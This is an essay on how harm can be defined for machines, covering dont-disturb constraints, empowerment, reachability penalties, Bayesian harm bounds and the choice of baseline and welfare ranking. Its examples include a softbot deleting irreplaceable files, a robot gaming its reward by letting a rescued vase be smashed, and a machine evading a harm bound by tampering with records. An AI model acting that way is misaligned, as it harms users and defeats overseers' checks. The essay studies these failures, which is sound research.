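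The fixed numbers can also poorly reflect how much a particular person loses from an injury. In *Potomac Electric Power Co. v. Director* (1980), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Terry Cross, a cable splicer whose knee injury had taken between 5% and 20% of the use of one leg but more than 40% of his earning capacity. The schedule gave him at most 20% of 288 weeks, or 57.6 weeks of payments, while an award based on lost earning capacity could have lasted as long as the disability. The Court held that he was entitled only to the scheduled amount, and accepted that the schedule might seriously undercompensate some workers.

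## Harm as disturbance or loss of options, defined for machines

An official applying a list of injuries can use judgement when a case doesn't fit, but the planning programs of the 1990s could not. Anyone who wanted such a program to avoid harm had to write each item on the list as a condition the program could check. Weld and Etzioni worked out a way to do this in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Later researchers tried to do without a list by having machines protect people's control over their surroundings or avoid making possible states of the world unreachable. None of these proposals requires a utility function for the people affected.

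A good way to test such a rule against harm is to check whether it allows curing and forbids poisoning. Suppose a robot nurse has two syringes, one that makes a sick patient well and one that makes a well patient sick. In a model with only two states, "well" and "sick", each change is the reverse of the other, so the rule needs some information that distinguishes the two states.

### Conditions a machine may not disturb

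One of Weld and Etzioni's examples is a "softbot", or software robot, that a user tells to bring disk use below 90%. It obeys by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. To prevent this, the user can add a constraint that covers every file f:

dont-disturb(f is on backup tape, or f exists).

In general, dont-disturb(C) means that if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan. The planner checks each action against the constraint before adding it. Suppose it considers deleting paper.tex, which isn't on tape. The deletion would make the condition false, so the planner has to try one of four repairs:

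1. *Disavow* the problem, if the file was already missing at the start. It wasn't.
2. *Confront* it. Some actions do damage only in certain circumstances, and the planner can make sure those circumstances don't arise. But deleting a file always removes it.
3. *Evade* it, by copying the file to tape first.
4. *Refuse* to delete the file, and look for another way to free up space.

The softbot therefore either backs up the paper before deleting it or finds something else to delete. If no plan satisfies the constraint, it disobeys the order. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that C be true again when the plan ends, and the softbot drops it if it conflicts with the user's goal. For example, a softbot can uncompress old mail to search it if it compresses the files again afterwards. In a hospital, a dont-disturb constraint on consciousness would rule out general anaesthetics, while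 a restore constraint would allow them if the patient wakes up.

With the constraint dont-disturb(the patient is well), the robot nurse can give the cure but not the poison. It passes the test only because the person who wrote the constraint chose the word "well". If that person had written "sick" by mistake, the same planner would have been allowed to poison healthy patients but not to cure anyone.

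A single condition isn't enough either, because the constraint protects only what is true at the start. The robot could make a sick patient much sicker without violating it. Preventing that would require further conditions, such as "the patient is no worse than mildly ill" and "the patient is no worse than seriously ill". A complete set of such conditions would amount to an ordinal ranking of the patient's states of health.

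Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function but decided against it because it would require too much computation, not because they thought harm was unrelated to value. A planner with constraints can stop at the first acceptable plan, while one that seeks the best plan may have to examine them all. Weld and Etzioni accepted that constraints can express less than utilities. For instance, if every available plan disturbs something on the list, the planner can't choose the least bad one.

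They also saw difficulties with the second half of Asimov's law, about inaction. Extending the constraints to cover damage that other people do might lead the machine to tidy up while its user was still working, or to neglect its own work to search for dangers it could prevent.

### Protecting a person's control

Salge and Polani doubted that a robot could apply a word like "harm" at all, since even lawyers argue about what it covers. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot should instead protect a person's *empowerment*. This is a measure, introduced by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, of how much control an agent has over the world it can perceive. For a single action, the formula is

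E = max I(A; S),

where A is the person's action and S is what the person perceives afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person might choose each action, because empowerment concerns what people could do and not what they will do. For longer periods, A becomes a sequence of actions.

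Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, our uncertainty about where she will end up is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between her choice and the room she ends up in is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other probabilities give a higher figure, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot locks three of the doors and pushes her through the fourth, she ends up in the same room whatever she tries to do, so her empowerment falls by 2 bits to log₂ 1 = 0.

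She can also lose control while all four rooms remain possible. Suppose that half the time the robot ignores her choice and carries her to a room picked at random. She then reaches the room she chose with probability 5/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8. Knowing her choice still leaves about 1.55 bits of uncertainty about where she ends up, so her empowerment is only about 0.45 bits.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a robot maximises a person's empowerment. When a laser beam blocks the person's way, the robot, which the beam can't damage, moves into it so that the person can get past. The robot also avoids standing in the person's way. Killing someone reduces that person's empowerment to zero, so the robot would also have reason to stop a bullet.

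Empowerment often distinguishes curing from poisoning. If a sickness confines a patient to bed, curing her raises her empowerment and poisoning her lowers it, so the robot doesn't have to be told that sickness is bad. The robot relies on a causal model of what she can do in each state and on the assumption that more control is better for her.

That assumption fails in some cases. The boy who holds a gun to his own head can do everything he could do without the gun, and can also shoot himself. If he has three other distinguishable futures, taking the gun away reduces his empowerment from 2 bits (log₂ 4) to about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). He has fewer options, but nearly everyone would say he is better off.

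A person can also suffer without losing any options. Suppose a poison gives the woman in the hall a constant headache but has no other effect. She can still go into any of the four rooms, so her empowerment is still 2 bits, and curing the headache wouldn't change it. Severe pain does often limit what people can do, but empowerment then falls because of the limitation, not the pain. Including pain among the things she can perceive doesn't make empowerment a measure of this harm. If she could switch the headache on and off in each room, she would have eight distinguishable futures and 3 bits of empowerment, more than someone who never has headaches.

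Salge and Polani, who don't present empowerment as a complete account of ethical behaviour, discuss two choices that affect its results. The first is how far ahead the robot looks. A robot that looks only an hour ahead would object to an anaesthetic, while one that looks a year ahead might recommend the operation. The second is which of the person's senses to include in the model. If the model includes only the person's position, the robot protects only freedom of movement. Someone therefore has to decide which abilities are worth protecting, which is partly a judgement about welfare.

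### Counting goals instead of outcomes

More recent work has tried to separate useful from useless control. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant that maximises empowerment may give people a lot of control over things that serve none of their goals. For example, a panel that can produce 1,000 patterns of coloured light gives its user almost 10 bits of empowerment, while four doors leading to everything she might want give her only 2.

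They also show that mutual information can stay the same even when every attempt to reach a goal fails. Suppose someone swaps the labels on the cure and the poison. Patients who reach for the cure now get the poison, and a would-be poisoner cures people. Nobody gets what they wanted, but an observer can still infer from each result exactly what the person was trying to do.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) therefore measure a person's power by the goals that person could attain. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. The person's power is

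log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all possible goals,

where ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. They suggest a value of 2. Someone who can choose between four goals and be certain of attaining the chosen one has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and someone with one certain goal has 0. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits as well. Swapping the labels now reduces the measure, because patients who want to be cured fail.

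To calculate C(g), the machine needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including the mistakes they make. It doesn't try to find out what a particular person wants. Many other approaches require more than this, but the method still needs a model of people, which Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to leave out.

The formula treats all goals alike, including being sick and being well. Replacing a guaranteed route to health with a guaranteed route to illness would therefore leave the total unchanged if no other goal depended on health. But health helps people work, travel and see their friends, and few goals require illness. So a cure will usually increase a patient's power, but only because the list of possible goals contains many that need good health. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have.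 The machine would then be using general information about what people want, even if it knew nothing about the patient's own wishes.

Protecting one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase a user's empowerment in small grid worlds shared with a bystander. The assistants could move boxes, which sometimes blocked the bystander's way. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. A rule against harm would have to cover everyone the machine affects, and someone would have to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's.

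### Penalties for closing off states

Another approach penalises a machine for its side effects on the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward the machine gets for its task. The penalty depends on which states of the world the machine can still bring about, compared with a baseline. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the machine could get from state x to state s, and 0 if it couldn't. (In another version, R is lower for states that take longer to reach.) If the world is now in state x and the baseline is state b, the penalty is proportional to

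the average over all states s of max{0, R(b; s) − R(x; s)}.

Suppose there are three vases, each either intact or broken, which gives eight possible states. In the baseline all three are intact, and the machine can reach any of the eight states. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so the average loss is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it loses seven states and the average loss is 7/8. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the machine can return to the baseline, would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

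If the baseline is the state in which the machine started, a robot in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, since eating is irreversible. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be had the machine never acted, a robot with the task of rescuing a vase from the belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare what would follow from each action with what would follow from doing nothing at that moment.

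Counting states also requires deciding which of them are alike. If a model recorded the position of every speck of dust, almost any action would put a vast number of states out of reach, so the modeller has to ignore differences that don't matter. Replacing a broken vase with an identical one repairs the damage only if the model treats the two vases as the same. It would be monstrous to treat patients that way and let a hospital make up for a death by admitting someone similar. The penalty itself provides no basis for treating vases, but not people, as interchangeable.

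In the simplest model of the robot nurse, the penalty fails the test. Suppose the cure gives permanent immunity and the poison does permanent damage. In the baseline, the robot could bring about either "well" or "sick". The cure makes "sick" unreachable and the poison makes "well" unreachable, so the average loss is 1/2 in both cases. A more detailed model would usually favour the cure, because a healthy patient can be in more places and do more things, but this again assumes that more possibilities are better.

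Krakovna and colleagues mention that people value some states more than others, and suggest giving the valued states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. If "well" had a weight of 0.9 and "sick" a weight of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.9 for the poison and 0.1 for the cure, and the difference would come from the weights.

Reachability detects some changes that empowerment misses. If a machine destroyed a dish of sushi and replaced it with a vase, the number of possible outcomes and the level of empowerment might both stay the same. A reachability penalty would count the loss of the sushi, but it would also penalise the opposite exchange, without indicating which was an improvement. It can also miss a loss of freedom, because it measures what the *machine* can bring about. A robot nurse that locks a patient in a room and keeps the key can still reach every state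 it could reach before, although the patient can't leave.

Turner and colleagues generalised this approach as *attainable utility preservation*, which replaces the list of states with a set of reward functions and penalises changes in how well the machine could score on each. If every function in the set rewards the patient being well, permanent poisoning brings a penalty and a permanent cure doesn't. If half of them reward the patient being sick, the two penalties are equal again. Whoever chooses the reward functions therefore decides whether curing and poisoning receive different penalties.

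Researchers were still using and extending these methods in 2025 and 2026. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step and penalises only the changes that several value functions count as negative. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to any scoring function and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations, though the guarantee depends on the quality of the scores. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure how much an agent changes its environment, rather than to judge how well it has done.

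*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on language models could do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the share of "trap" favours that harmed the absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, lowering the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters had to specify what counted as harm before they could apply the penalty.

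### Limiting the probability of a harm that someone else defines

Bengio and his co-authors leave that specification open and ask how a machine could keep the probability of harm low when it isn't sure how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) represent harm by a variable H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The machine considers several theories of the world, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. For any proposed action, it picks out a cautious theory, the one with the highest value of

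probability of the theory × probability of harm if the theory is true.

Suppose a robot nurse is deciding whether to give a new drug. One theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 1% chance of harm, and another has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 60% chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.009 and 0.06, so the second theory is the cautious one because its product is larger. The average chance of harm is 0.009 + 0.06 = 6.9%, which is below a limit of 10%. But the robot uses the 60% chance from the cautious theory, which is above the limit, so it doesn't give the drug.

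After enough observations, the true probability of harm is provably no higher than the cautious theory implies, provided that the true theory is among those considered and the observations are independent and come from the same source. For other kinds of data, a bound based on the most pessimistic of a set of plausible theories provably holds with high probability.

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The most cautious rules prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. Even a rule that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

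In this experiment, harm meant a reward above a certain threshold, so the harmful outcomes were the ones that earned the agent the most reward. The proofs hold for any definition of H. If H were set to 1 when a patient is cured instead of poisoned, the rule would block cures with the same guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues mention the definitions by Richens and colleagues and by Beckers and colleagues as existing ways to quantify harm. One could, for example, set H to 1 whenever the first formula gives a loss above some threshold, but that formula needs the patient's utilities. They also suggest that a language model with knowledge of human preferences could estimate H, "perhaps unreliably". The machine would then get its information about what is bad for people from human writing. They list as an open problem how to turn a rule in ordinary language into a variable with probabilities attached.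 One proposal is to learn several formal interpretations of the rule and keep track of how likely each one is.

A further difficulty with learning from labelled examples is that the theories "H is 1 when harm occurs" and "H is 1 when someone records harm" fit the records equally well as long as the records are accurate. A machine that adopted the second theory could stay within its limit on harm while poisoning patients in ways nobody would notice. Bengio and colleagues propose making the machine cautious enough to keep both theories in its plausible set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the machine will then avoid tampering as long as the records remain accurate.

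## How the default is chosen and whether that needs welfare

A comparative definition of harm needs a default to compare against. Richens and colleagues use a default action and Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility, but neither group gives a general method for choosing one. A hospital could write a default action, such as "no treatment" or "the usual drug at the usual dose", into a program without knowing how well anyone's life is going. It couldn't do this with a default utility, because that is a level on the scale that ranks outcomes for the patient. Even if the hospital set the default to the utility of a named outcome, such as "able to walk without pain", it would still have to specify which other outcomes are worse for the patient.

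With either kind of default, comparing the outcomes requires a utility function, but only some defaults can be chosen before that function is specified.

| Benchmark | What fixes it | Can one fix it without knowing anyone's welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | A description of inaction | Usually |
| The standard of care | Guidelines or usual practice | Yes, though whoever wrote the guidelines had to judge what is good for patients |
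| What others owe the person | Laws, contracts, promises, moral argument | Only where a rule or agreement already settles it |
| What is customary | Records of what people usually do | Yes |
| The person's earlier condition | A date, and a description of the person then | Yes, but not whether a later change is for the worse |
| The best available act | A ranking of the possible acts | No |

### No treatment or standard care

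Beckers and colleagues object to the two most natural default actions in medicine. In the earlier example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients, if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. A rule that only minimised harm would then leave patients untreated instead of giving them treatment 2, which saves 80% of them. *Quantifying Harm* calls this result inappropriate. If standard care is the default, the doctor whose patient had a rare allergic reaction to the standard drug counts as having done no harm.

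The objection about treating nobody is weaker against the agent that Richens and colleagues propose, because that agent maximises expected utility minus λ times the harm. With no treatment as the default, leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues used a λ of 100 in their study of aripiprazole. With that value and no other treatment available, the agent would withhold treatment 2 and half the patients would die.

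Their answer to both objections is that harm is always harm compared with a stated default. They don't claim that the default action is harmless, only that no action is harmful compared with itself. Under the same assumptions as before about who is robust, resistant or allergic, the expected harm of each option against each default is:

| Option | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
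|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Someone writing the leaflet for a new drug would want the column for no treatment. A court considering whether a doctor should have given treatment 1 would want the middle column. The figures don't conflict, because they are measured against different defaults.

Richens and colleagues usually take the default from the wording of the question or from somebody's duties, which works well when people know which question they are asking. They compare a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 with a passing bystander who has no duty of care. Each leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies. For the doctor, the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the harm is 0.6. For the bystander, the default is to do nothing, so the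 harm is 0. The harm differs only because the duty does, since the inaction, the death and the patient's utilities are the same in both cases.

Norcross holds that harm is always relative to an alternative, so he would say that "do no harm" is incomplete as a machine's only instruction. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston disagrees with him and defends ordinary claims that an act harms someone, made without naming an alternative. Even if Eggleston is right about what such claims mean, an engineer still has to give the machine something to compare an act with.

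"Standard care" can be ambiguous. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do but sometimes overlooks an operable tumour. It misses one patient's tumour, and the patient dies without surgery. The family says that a human reader would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that one should compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy. Describing either benchmark requires no view about welfare, but a court couldn't tell from the descriptions which one to use.

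One way to avoid choosing a default is to measure harm against every possible action and keep the largest figure, which in effect makes the best available act the default. Richens and colleagues mention this option and reject it for all their examples. Under it, a friend who gives you $50 when she could have given you $100 has harmed you. This benchmark always needs some measure of welfare, because we can't say which act is best for someone without ranking the outcomes.

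### Custom and habit

In another case from Beckers and colleagues, Batman considers tipping his waiter but keeps the money. Saying that he harmed the waiter sounds reasonable to Americans, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. If the waiter's utility is 1 with the tip and 0 without it, the equations and utilities are the same in both places, and keeping the money causes an outcome with utility 0 rather than 1. If the default is 1 in the United States and 0 in Europe, Batman does a harm of 1 in the United States and 0 in Europe, where the waiter has not fallen below the default.

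Beckers and colleagues treat tipping as the default in America because waiters there almost always get a tip and because their income depends heavily on tips. Restaurant receipts could establish how often people tip without any measure of welfare, but how much a waiter depends on the money is a fact about his welfare. The two reasons can support different defaults, as they would if a rich actor waited tables for a week to prepare for a role. Custom is also a poor benchmark where people customarily treat others badly. If every employer in a town cheats the farmhands of a tenth of their pay, a default based on custom implies that none of the employers does any harm.

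Because customs often allow a range, *Quantifying Harm* proposes replacing the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. An outcome below d_h can be a harm, one above d_b can be a benefit, and anything in between is neither. Suppose guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a gift worth between $15 and $20, and treat the price as the utility. If a guest could have brought a normal gift, bringing one worth $10 does a harm of 5, and bringing one worth $30 confers a benefit of 10. A $17 gift is neither a harm nor a benefit.

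The interval matches the way people talk about gifts and tips, but under it benefit minus harm no longer always equals the difference in expected utility. A guest who brings a $15 gift instead of a $20 one leaves the child $5 worse off on this scale, but does no harm and confers no benefit. Using the interval also requires placing two levels on the utility scale instead of one. Prices are an unreliable guide to those levels, since a child may get more pleasure from a $5 kite than from a $20 jumper.

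Moving the default can also reverse a recommendation. The patient in the earlier example can stay on medication worth 0.5 or risk surgery that kills with a small probability p and otherwise cures. Minimising expected harm favours surgery if the default is full health, and the medication if the default is 0.5. For a default d between those levels, the medication's expected harm is (1 − p) × (d − 0.5), because surgery would have cured a share 1 − p of such patients, and the expected harm of surgery is 0.5p. These are equal at d = 0.5/(1 − p), which is about 0.505 if p is 1%. A patient who regards her present state as just acceptable should therefore stay on the medication, while one who regards it as very slightly less than acceptable should have the operation. A doctor would need to know a great deal about how the patient sees her own life to set the default that precisely.

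### The person's earlier condition

Comparing people with their own past seems to avoid both hypothetical alternatives and arguments about duty. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, holds that people suffer harm only if something has caused one of their interests to deteriorate over time. In his example, A's fire burns down B's house and uses up the fuel that a second fire needed to get there. Without A's fire, the second fire would have reached the house at the same moment and left B no better off, so the counterfactual account implies that A did no harm. Perry thinks this is plainly wrong. On his account, A harmed B because the house was standing until A's fire destroyed it.

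Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a similar definition, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be worse off than before. The definition needs the causal condition to avoid counting a treatment as harmful when it slows a worsening disease without stopping it. The patient is worse off after such a treatment than before it, but because of the disease rather than the treatment.

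Perry himself raises two difficult cases. In one, someone injures a woman before she conceives, and as a result her child develops only one arm. In the other, someone prevents a sick person from recovering, like the mother whose drug made her son's symptoms chronic. Both seem to be harms, yet neither the child's condition nor the sick person's has deteriorated. Perry tentatively suggests that a foetus has a natural potential to develop two arms, and a body a natural potential to heal, so interfering with either does make the person's condition worse. He admits that this argument is shaky. Identifying what a potential would have led to requires working out what would have happened without the interference, so the benchmark is no longer the person's earlier condition.

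Rescues raise a different problem. A distracted driver is about to hit you as you cross the street, and a stranger pushes you out of the way. You fall and skin your knee. The push leaves you worse off than you were a moment before, but most people would say it does you good overall. Zhou is defining pro tanto harm, so he can accept that the push harms your knee and leave the overall verdict for later. But if we also measure benefits against your earlier condition, the push has no benefit to outweigh the skinned knee, because you were already alive and well before it.

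The comparison also depends on how far back the earlier condition is. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case of Shiffrin's in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while saving her from drowning in a river. A second before the rescue Betty was about to die, and an hour before it she was safe on the bank and uninjured. Beckers and colleagues face the same choice when they set a default utility. If the default is the utility of drowning, Veronica did no harm, which they find defensible because survival was presumably all that mattered to Betty at that moment. If the default is the utility of being safe and uninjured, Veronica harmed her, provided that a gentler rescue was possible.

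A doctor can record that a leg was sound on Monday and broken on Tuesday without knowing anything about the patient's life. It is easy to see that this change is for the worse, but other changes can be harder to judge. Perry says that it takes moral argument to decide what belongs to a person's interests and which effects on them are adverse. The "worse off" half of Unruh's hybrid account also compares a person's condition with an earlier one, and she finds this more plausible than a counterfactual comparison.

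### What others owe, and doing nothing

Feinberg, whose account Perry was criticising, imagined a doctor who improves a patient's condition but negligently does less for him than she should have. The patient is better off than he was before, and better off than if she had never seen him. Feinberg nevertheless thought that she had harmed him, because he was worse off than he would have been had she done her duty. This is the natural verdict for a court, but its benchmark depends on what the doctor owed the patient, which nobody can find out by examining him.

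Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, argues against using what the agent ought to have done as the default. Suppose a dog is about to attack your toddler, and you can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures its shoulder. You clearly harm the dog, but you do what you ought to do, so this default implies that you don't harm it. Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent. He adds that a good benchmark should hold outside factors, such as an existing illness, constant and should replace the act with something neutral. In the case of Knight and Phil, for example, dismemberment isn't a neutral alternative to choking.

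He thinks one benchmark meets all three requirements: an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. Knight harmed Phil, because Phil would have been fine if Knight had left him alone. The stranger who pushed you out of the way of the car did you no harm overall. The definition also seems attractive for machines, because defining "nothing" requires neither a theory of duty nor a theory of welfare.

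Everything we do affects other people a little. Even breathing in a shared room uses up some oxygen. Immerman considers two meanings of "doing nothing". If it means neither harming nor benefiting the person, the definition of harm becomes circular. If it means doing virtually nothing, we need a rule for deciding which effects are too small to matter, and the obvious rule is that they make almost no difference to anyone's welfare.

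Johansson and Risberg object that the definition can give implausible results when an agent does several things at once. A torturer burns a prisoner with one hand, which lowers his welfare by 50, and with the other gives him a painkiller that raises it by 10. The prisoner ends up 40 below where he would have been had the torturer done nothing to him, so the definition implies that giving the painkiller harmed him. We could instead compare this outcome with one in which the torturer only burns him, but then the alternative would no longer be doing nothing. *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023) grants that the account handles some cases of preemption and omission better than the usual comparison, but finds its implications implausible in other, similar cases.

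Neglect is a more practical worry. If you don't feed your dog, you do nothing to it. Immerman accepts that neglecting a pet is very wrong without being a harm, and he points out that letting your niece drown is terrible but drowning her would be worse. This position is reasonable for someone who also has other moral rules, but a care robot whose only rule is against harm in this sense could let a bedridden patient starve.

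### How people set defaults

If people's judgements of harm follow a default, experiments might show what determines it. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues cite a gambling study as evidence that people use a context-dependent default. In that study, *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference* (2016), Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues had people choose between options in contexts with different typical rewards. People's choices differed between high-value and low-value contexts even when the possible winnings and their probabilities were the same, and even though they knew that the context didn't affect the odds. To explain this, Rigoli and colleagues suppose that the subjective value of a sum adapts to its context. Beckers and colleagues think the results fit a shift in the default just as well, with people expecting more in the high-value context.

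*Better than expected*, which tests the same model, uses one context in which the amount at stake is £2 or £6 and another in which it is £6 or £10. Getting £6 is good news in the first context and bad news in the second. If people took the midpoints, £4 and £8, as their defaults, £6 would put them £2 above the default in the first context and £2 below it in the second.

This is only indirect evidence about harm, because the people in these experiments were gambling for themselves and were not asked about harm. A more direct experiment would describe a waiter who gets no tip, vary the local custom while keeping his income and everything else fixed, and ask whether the customer harmed him. It could also separate the two explanations by asking how well off the waiter is. Those answers should change with the custom if context changes the utility, but if context changes only the default, only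 the judgements of harm should change.

Even clear results would show which defaults people use, but not whether those defaults are right. People who expect little will have low defaults, whether they have adjusted to an illness or to a cruel employer. It may be sensible to respect the adjustment to illness, but few people would want a machine to count further cruelty as harmless because the employee expects little.

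### What could settle the choice

Knowing everyone's welfare would not be enough to choose the default. The American and European waiters have the same utilities, as do the patients of the doctor and the bystander, but the verdicts about harm differ within each pair. The benchmark has to come from something else, often the purpose of the question. People who want to know a drug's side effects need to compare it with no treatment, while people investigating malpractice need to compare what happened with proper care. Perry thinks a court should establish harm by comparing the victim's condition with what it was before, but should often set compensation by asking how the victim would have fared without the wrong. Once the purpose is clear, anyone can apply these benchmarks without a moral theory.

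Some disputes are about welfare even though they appear to be about the default. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be using different defaults. But suppose the doctor can only end the patient's life or let it continue. If death is better for the patient than continuing to live, euthanasia fails condition H2 and harms nobody, whatever the default. The default matters only if death is worse. Defenders of euthanasia usually say that death is better for such a patient, so they disagree with their opponents mainly about how good the rest of the patient's life would be.

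Where neither purpose nor custom provides a default, someone has to decide what people may reasonably expect of one another, which is a moral judgement. If the definition includes that judgement, so that harm means leaving people worse off than they have a right to be, we can't then use harm to explain what their rights are. Tahzib accepts a similar conclusion in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*. He argues that the harm principle, under which society may restrict freedom only to prevent harm, is shorthand for a larger moral theory and doesn't itself explain people's rights and duties.

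Two people could agree about everyone's welfare and still disagree about the default, but the choice of default usually depends partly on welfare. For example, whether a passer-by owes a stranger help depends a good deal on whether the stranger is drowning or wants a newspaper. A designer who builds a machine for one task, such as choosing drug doses, can set the default in advance. But a household robot would keep meeting situations its designer hadn't thought of, and to tell which ones called for help, it would need some idea of how much was at stake for the people involved.

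## How much must be known about welfare

Besides a default, anyone who wants to identify harm has to know which outcomes are better than which. A simple argument shows that causal facts alone can't supply this. Let A be 1 if a nurse gives a patient an injection and 0 if she doesn't, and let Y be the outcome. The only equation is

Y = A.

The patient gets the injection (A = 1), so Y = 1. In one story, Y = 1 means that the patient recovers and Y = 0 means that he dies, so the injection saved him. In another, Y = 1 means that the patient dies and Y = 0 means that he recovers without help, so the injection killed him. Both stories have the same equation, the same actual values and the same counterfactual, that Y would have been 0 without the injection. A definition that uses nothing else must count both injections as harmful or neither. To get both cases right, a definition must also include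 that recovery is better than death.

A modeller could avoid the coincidence by having Y = 1 mean recovery in both stories. The equation for the fatal injection would then be Y = 1 − A, and a definition could count an act as harmful if it lowers Y. But this works only if modellers always give the better outcome the higher number, and numbers assigned that way are a utility function.

The same difficulty arises for causation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, compare two stories. In one, lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire that either would have started alone. In the other, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the man survives. The missing poison and the antidote would each have been enough for survival, so the equations match those for the fire. The match seems to be a cause of the fire, but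 most people deny that the antidote caused the man to survive. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a definition of cause needs more than equations, and add an ordering of states of affairs by how normal they are.

But an ordering by normality can't replace a ranking of outcomes. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) discusses a recent definition of cause by Andreas and Günther, who label one value of each variable as the default and the other as deviant. They generally treat events as more deviant than omissions. Recovering and dying are both events, so this rule gives them the same label. Statistical normality can even rank the outcomes wrongly, since recovery is unusual on a ward where most patients die. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock note that "normality" can also refer to moral obligations and social conventions. A modeller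 who calls the patient's death morally abnormal can distinguish the two injections, but must first judge which outcome is worse.

### Variables with meanings

One reply is that the variables in a model have meanings. In the model of the heart attack, D stands for Batman's death, and a definition may use that fact. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. This would make no sense if the variables had no meaning. One could therefore define harming someone as causing their death. This definition would classify both injections correctly without mentioning utility.

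The reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the ranking. The definition works because its author chose death, rather than recovery, from all the things a variable might stand for. Some words, such as "injury", or "well" in the constraint on the robot nurse, already contain a ranking, supplied by whoever chose them.

A larger model with enough variables would have different equations for the two stories, because patients who recover can later eat, walk and go home, while dead patients can't. A machine could then distinguish recovery from death by structure alone, but it would still need a rule for deciding which was worse. It could prefer outcomes that leave people more options, as in empowerment, but that rule is also a ranking.

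*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) describes causal structure as objective and actual causation as partly value-laden, and recommends keeping the two separate. The same approach makes sense for harm, because if the ranking is a separate part of the model, people can see who chose it and argue about it. The argument from the two injections shows only that there must be a ranking, not that it must come from the patient or even that it must reflect what is good for the patient.

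### A list as a utility function

The least informative ranking that still distinguishes outcomes has two levels. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* uses a two-level ranking in its proof that checking for harm is computationally difficult.

1. Take any causal model without utilities, and any event in it, such as the crushing of Phil's windpipe.
2. Add an outcome variable O, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
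3. Give O = 1 a utility of 0 and O = 0 a utility of 1, and set the default utility to 1.

If the event happens, the utility is 0, which is below the default, so condition H1 holds. H2 requires the act to cause O = 1 rather than O = 0, which means causing the event. H3 always holds, because no alternative can have a utility below 0. The act therefore harms Phil, and strictly harms him, exactly when it causes the event.

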